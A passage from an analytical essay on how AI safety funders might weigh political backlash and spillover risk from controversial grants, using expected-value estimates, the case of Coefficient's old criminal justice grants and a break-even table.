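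A grant's size was a poor guide to the trouble it caused, since $24,000 was enough to connect Coefficient with abolishing ICE. The exposure also continued after the payments stopped. People's Action made its statement about immigration enforcement more than four years after the programme closed. Open Philanthropy had moved the work into a separate organisation, Just Impact, with $50 million in starting money, but critics still attributed the old grants to the original funder.

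The politics of criminal justice reform changed as well. Perry Bacon, a journalist at The New Republic, describes real momentum for reform from 2014 to 2020, after which even progressives backed away (Bacon, in *How Progressives Can Revive the Police Reform Movement*). His guest, the sociologist Alex Vitale, partly agreed, but thought the 2020 protests had raised expectations far beyond what a small movement could deliver. A grantmaker in 2016 could hardly have predicted this, but could have allowed for some chance that the subject would become a liability.

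Coefficient's spokesperson pointed out that the programme had funded the American Conservative Union's work on criminal justice, and that President Trump had signed the First Step Act, a bipartisan reform, in 2018. The grant to the Union was less than half a percent of the total, and it gave Coefficient a good reply to the attack but didn't prevent it.

Fox News didn't mention AI in its article on the old grants, so any connection with the fight over AI policy is an inference. But the outlet had attacked Moskovitz over AI regulation, and Mizell introduced him there as a Democratic megadonor. A history of grants to progressive groups makes that description more convincing to Republicans whose votes an AI bill would need. Coefficient's prominence in AI may also have led reporters to look through its older grants.

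Spillover can last for days or for years. Curi and Caputo reported that months before September 2026, some of Anthropic's staff had asked about a meeting between Amodei and Trump. White House officials advised against it because Amodei was "a little too weird" for the president. Amodei and Trump had dinner soon after the memo attacking effective altruism began circulating. By contrast, the effective altruism movement needed several years to recover from the fraud of its donor Sam Bankman-Fried, according to an AFP report in Khaleej Times.

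S should also include rare but severe losses. In the letter published by the Senate Finance Committee, senators cited a report that Treasury officials wanted to finish much of a crackdown on left-leaning nonprofits before the midterms. The report named no AI safety funder. But if a grant added a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a tax exemption worth 500 units, the expected loss from that risk alone would be 0.5 units, as much as all of S in the invented example.

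The more a funder gives to other causes, the more it can lose from backlash. Coefficient is giving roughly $2 billion in 2026. If a controversial grant made that money 0.1% less effective, the loss would be $2 million, or 2 units, and the example's net value would fall to −0.2. A donor who funds only AI policy could make the same grant with much less spillover, so a large funder with many causes may do better to leave some risky grants to others.

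### What funders do about the risk

None of the large AI safety funders appears to have published a method for pricing backlash. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, has come closest to explaining his attitude toward it. He told Smith that philanthropy should support causes that have a strong ethical argument but might never persuade half the voters. In the same interview, he defended the early AI grants as a low chance of a very large result, which amounts to a small Δp multiplied by a very large V.

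Berger said that the effective altruism label carries "a lot of baggage" and that many of Coefficient's staff come from outside the movement, but he didn't say how much reputational harm would be too much. Coefficient still pays for much of the movement's infrastructure, so it has accepted some reputational risk instead of cutting ties.

Leicht advises donors to say early which policies they want to support, so that suitable groups can form before the money arrives. He also wants established philanthropies to find founders and start some of these groups. If his plan works, it would lower q1.

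These approaches may all be sensible, but a programme officer can't use them to decide between two grants. A simple improvement would be to require every policy proposal to include estimates of q0, q1, L and S, with a sentence of evidence for each.

### Objections to the calculation

Some advocates would say that backlash can help a cause by drawing attention to it. If so, that benefit should be counted in Δp. In the invented example, backlash and spillover together subtract 3.7 units, so the extra attention would have to raise the bill's chances by another 3.7 percentage points to offset them.

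In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Zvi Mowshowitz attributes the rise in public concern during the administration's 2026 attacks to the Hugging Face incident and Jacob Coxon's resignation, which weakens the rise as evidence for this objection. He also says Congressman Greg Casar had already become worried after reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superintelligent AI.

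In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026), the philosopher Peter Singer, who helped start effective altruism, answered the administration by citing The Economist for the claim that most people familiar with the movement's principles support it. People who have learned those principles are likely to be unusually sympathetic, and we can't tell from the figure whether the attacks won anyone over. Attention doesn't always bring victory either, since the fight in New York raised Bores's profile and he still lost. Unless it has a specific reason to expect new votes for the bill, a funder should add little or nothing to Δp for publicity.

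A stronger objection is that a funder that retreats from every threat gives its opponents a veto. Threats are easy to make, and opponents will make more of them if they work. Leicht reports that campaign operatives used this argument to defend the spending on Bores.

Standing firm can therefore benefit the funder's later grants, and this benefit reduces S or makes it negative. If the benefit were worth 1 unit in the invented example, S would fall from 0.5 to −0.5 and the net value would rise from 1.3 to 2.3. Using the formula also gives the funder some protection against bluffing. A threat that opponents would carry out anyway raises q0 as much as q1, so it doesn't change the net value, and a threat they would never carry out shouldn't raise q1. The funder should give more weight to what opponents have done before and what they stand to lose than to what they say they will do.

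This argument doesn't justify ignoring every warning. A funder gains most from showing resolve when opponents are watching and future grants depend on the same fight. Showing resolve would have been a poor reason for the Ford Foundation to defend its awards to Robert Kennedy's aides, which served none of its policy goals.

The last objection, that all these numbers are guesses, is correct. The most important number, how much a grant raises the risk, is nearly impossible to check. To detect a rise from 30% to 34% by the usual statistical standards, a researcher would need roughly 2,100 campaigns with such a grant and as many without, but Coefficient made only 226 AI safety grants of all kinds in 2025.

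Uncertainty turns every term into a range, so the funder can work backwards. It doesn't need to know q1 − q0 exactly, only whether it is likely to be above or below the break-even point. With V at 100 units and S at 0.5, as in the example, and before the grant's own cost, the break-even points are:

| Rise in the bill's chances | L = 40 units | L = 80 units | L = 160 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percentage points | 3.8 points | 1.9 points | 0.9 points |
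| 5 percentage points | 11.3 points | 5.6 points | 2.8 points |
| 10 percentage points | 23.8 points | 11.9 points | 5.9 points |

If outside forecasters put the added risk between 1 and 3 points, the grant passes easily in the bottom row and is doubtful in the top one. The funder should then spend its remaining time on Δp rather than on whether the added risk is 2 points or 3. If the forecasts range from 1 point to 15, the calculation can't settle whether to make the grant, and a smaller or quieter first grant may be the best way to learn more.

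A funder that approves a grant without considering backlash is implicitly assuming that q1 equals q0, while one that rejects it because the subject is controversial is assuming a large difference between them. Writing the estimates down at least lets a colleague dispute a particular number before the money goes out.
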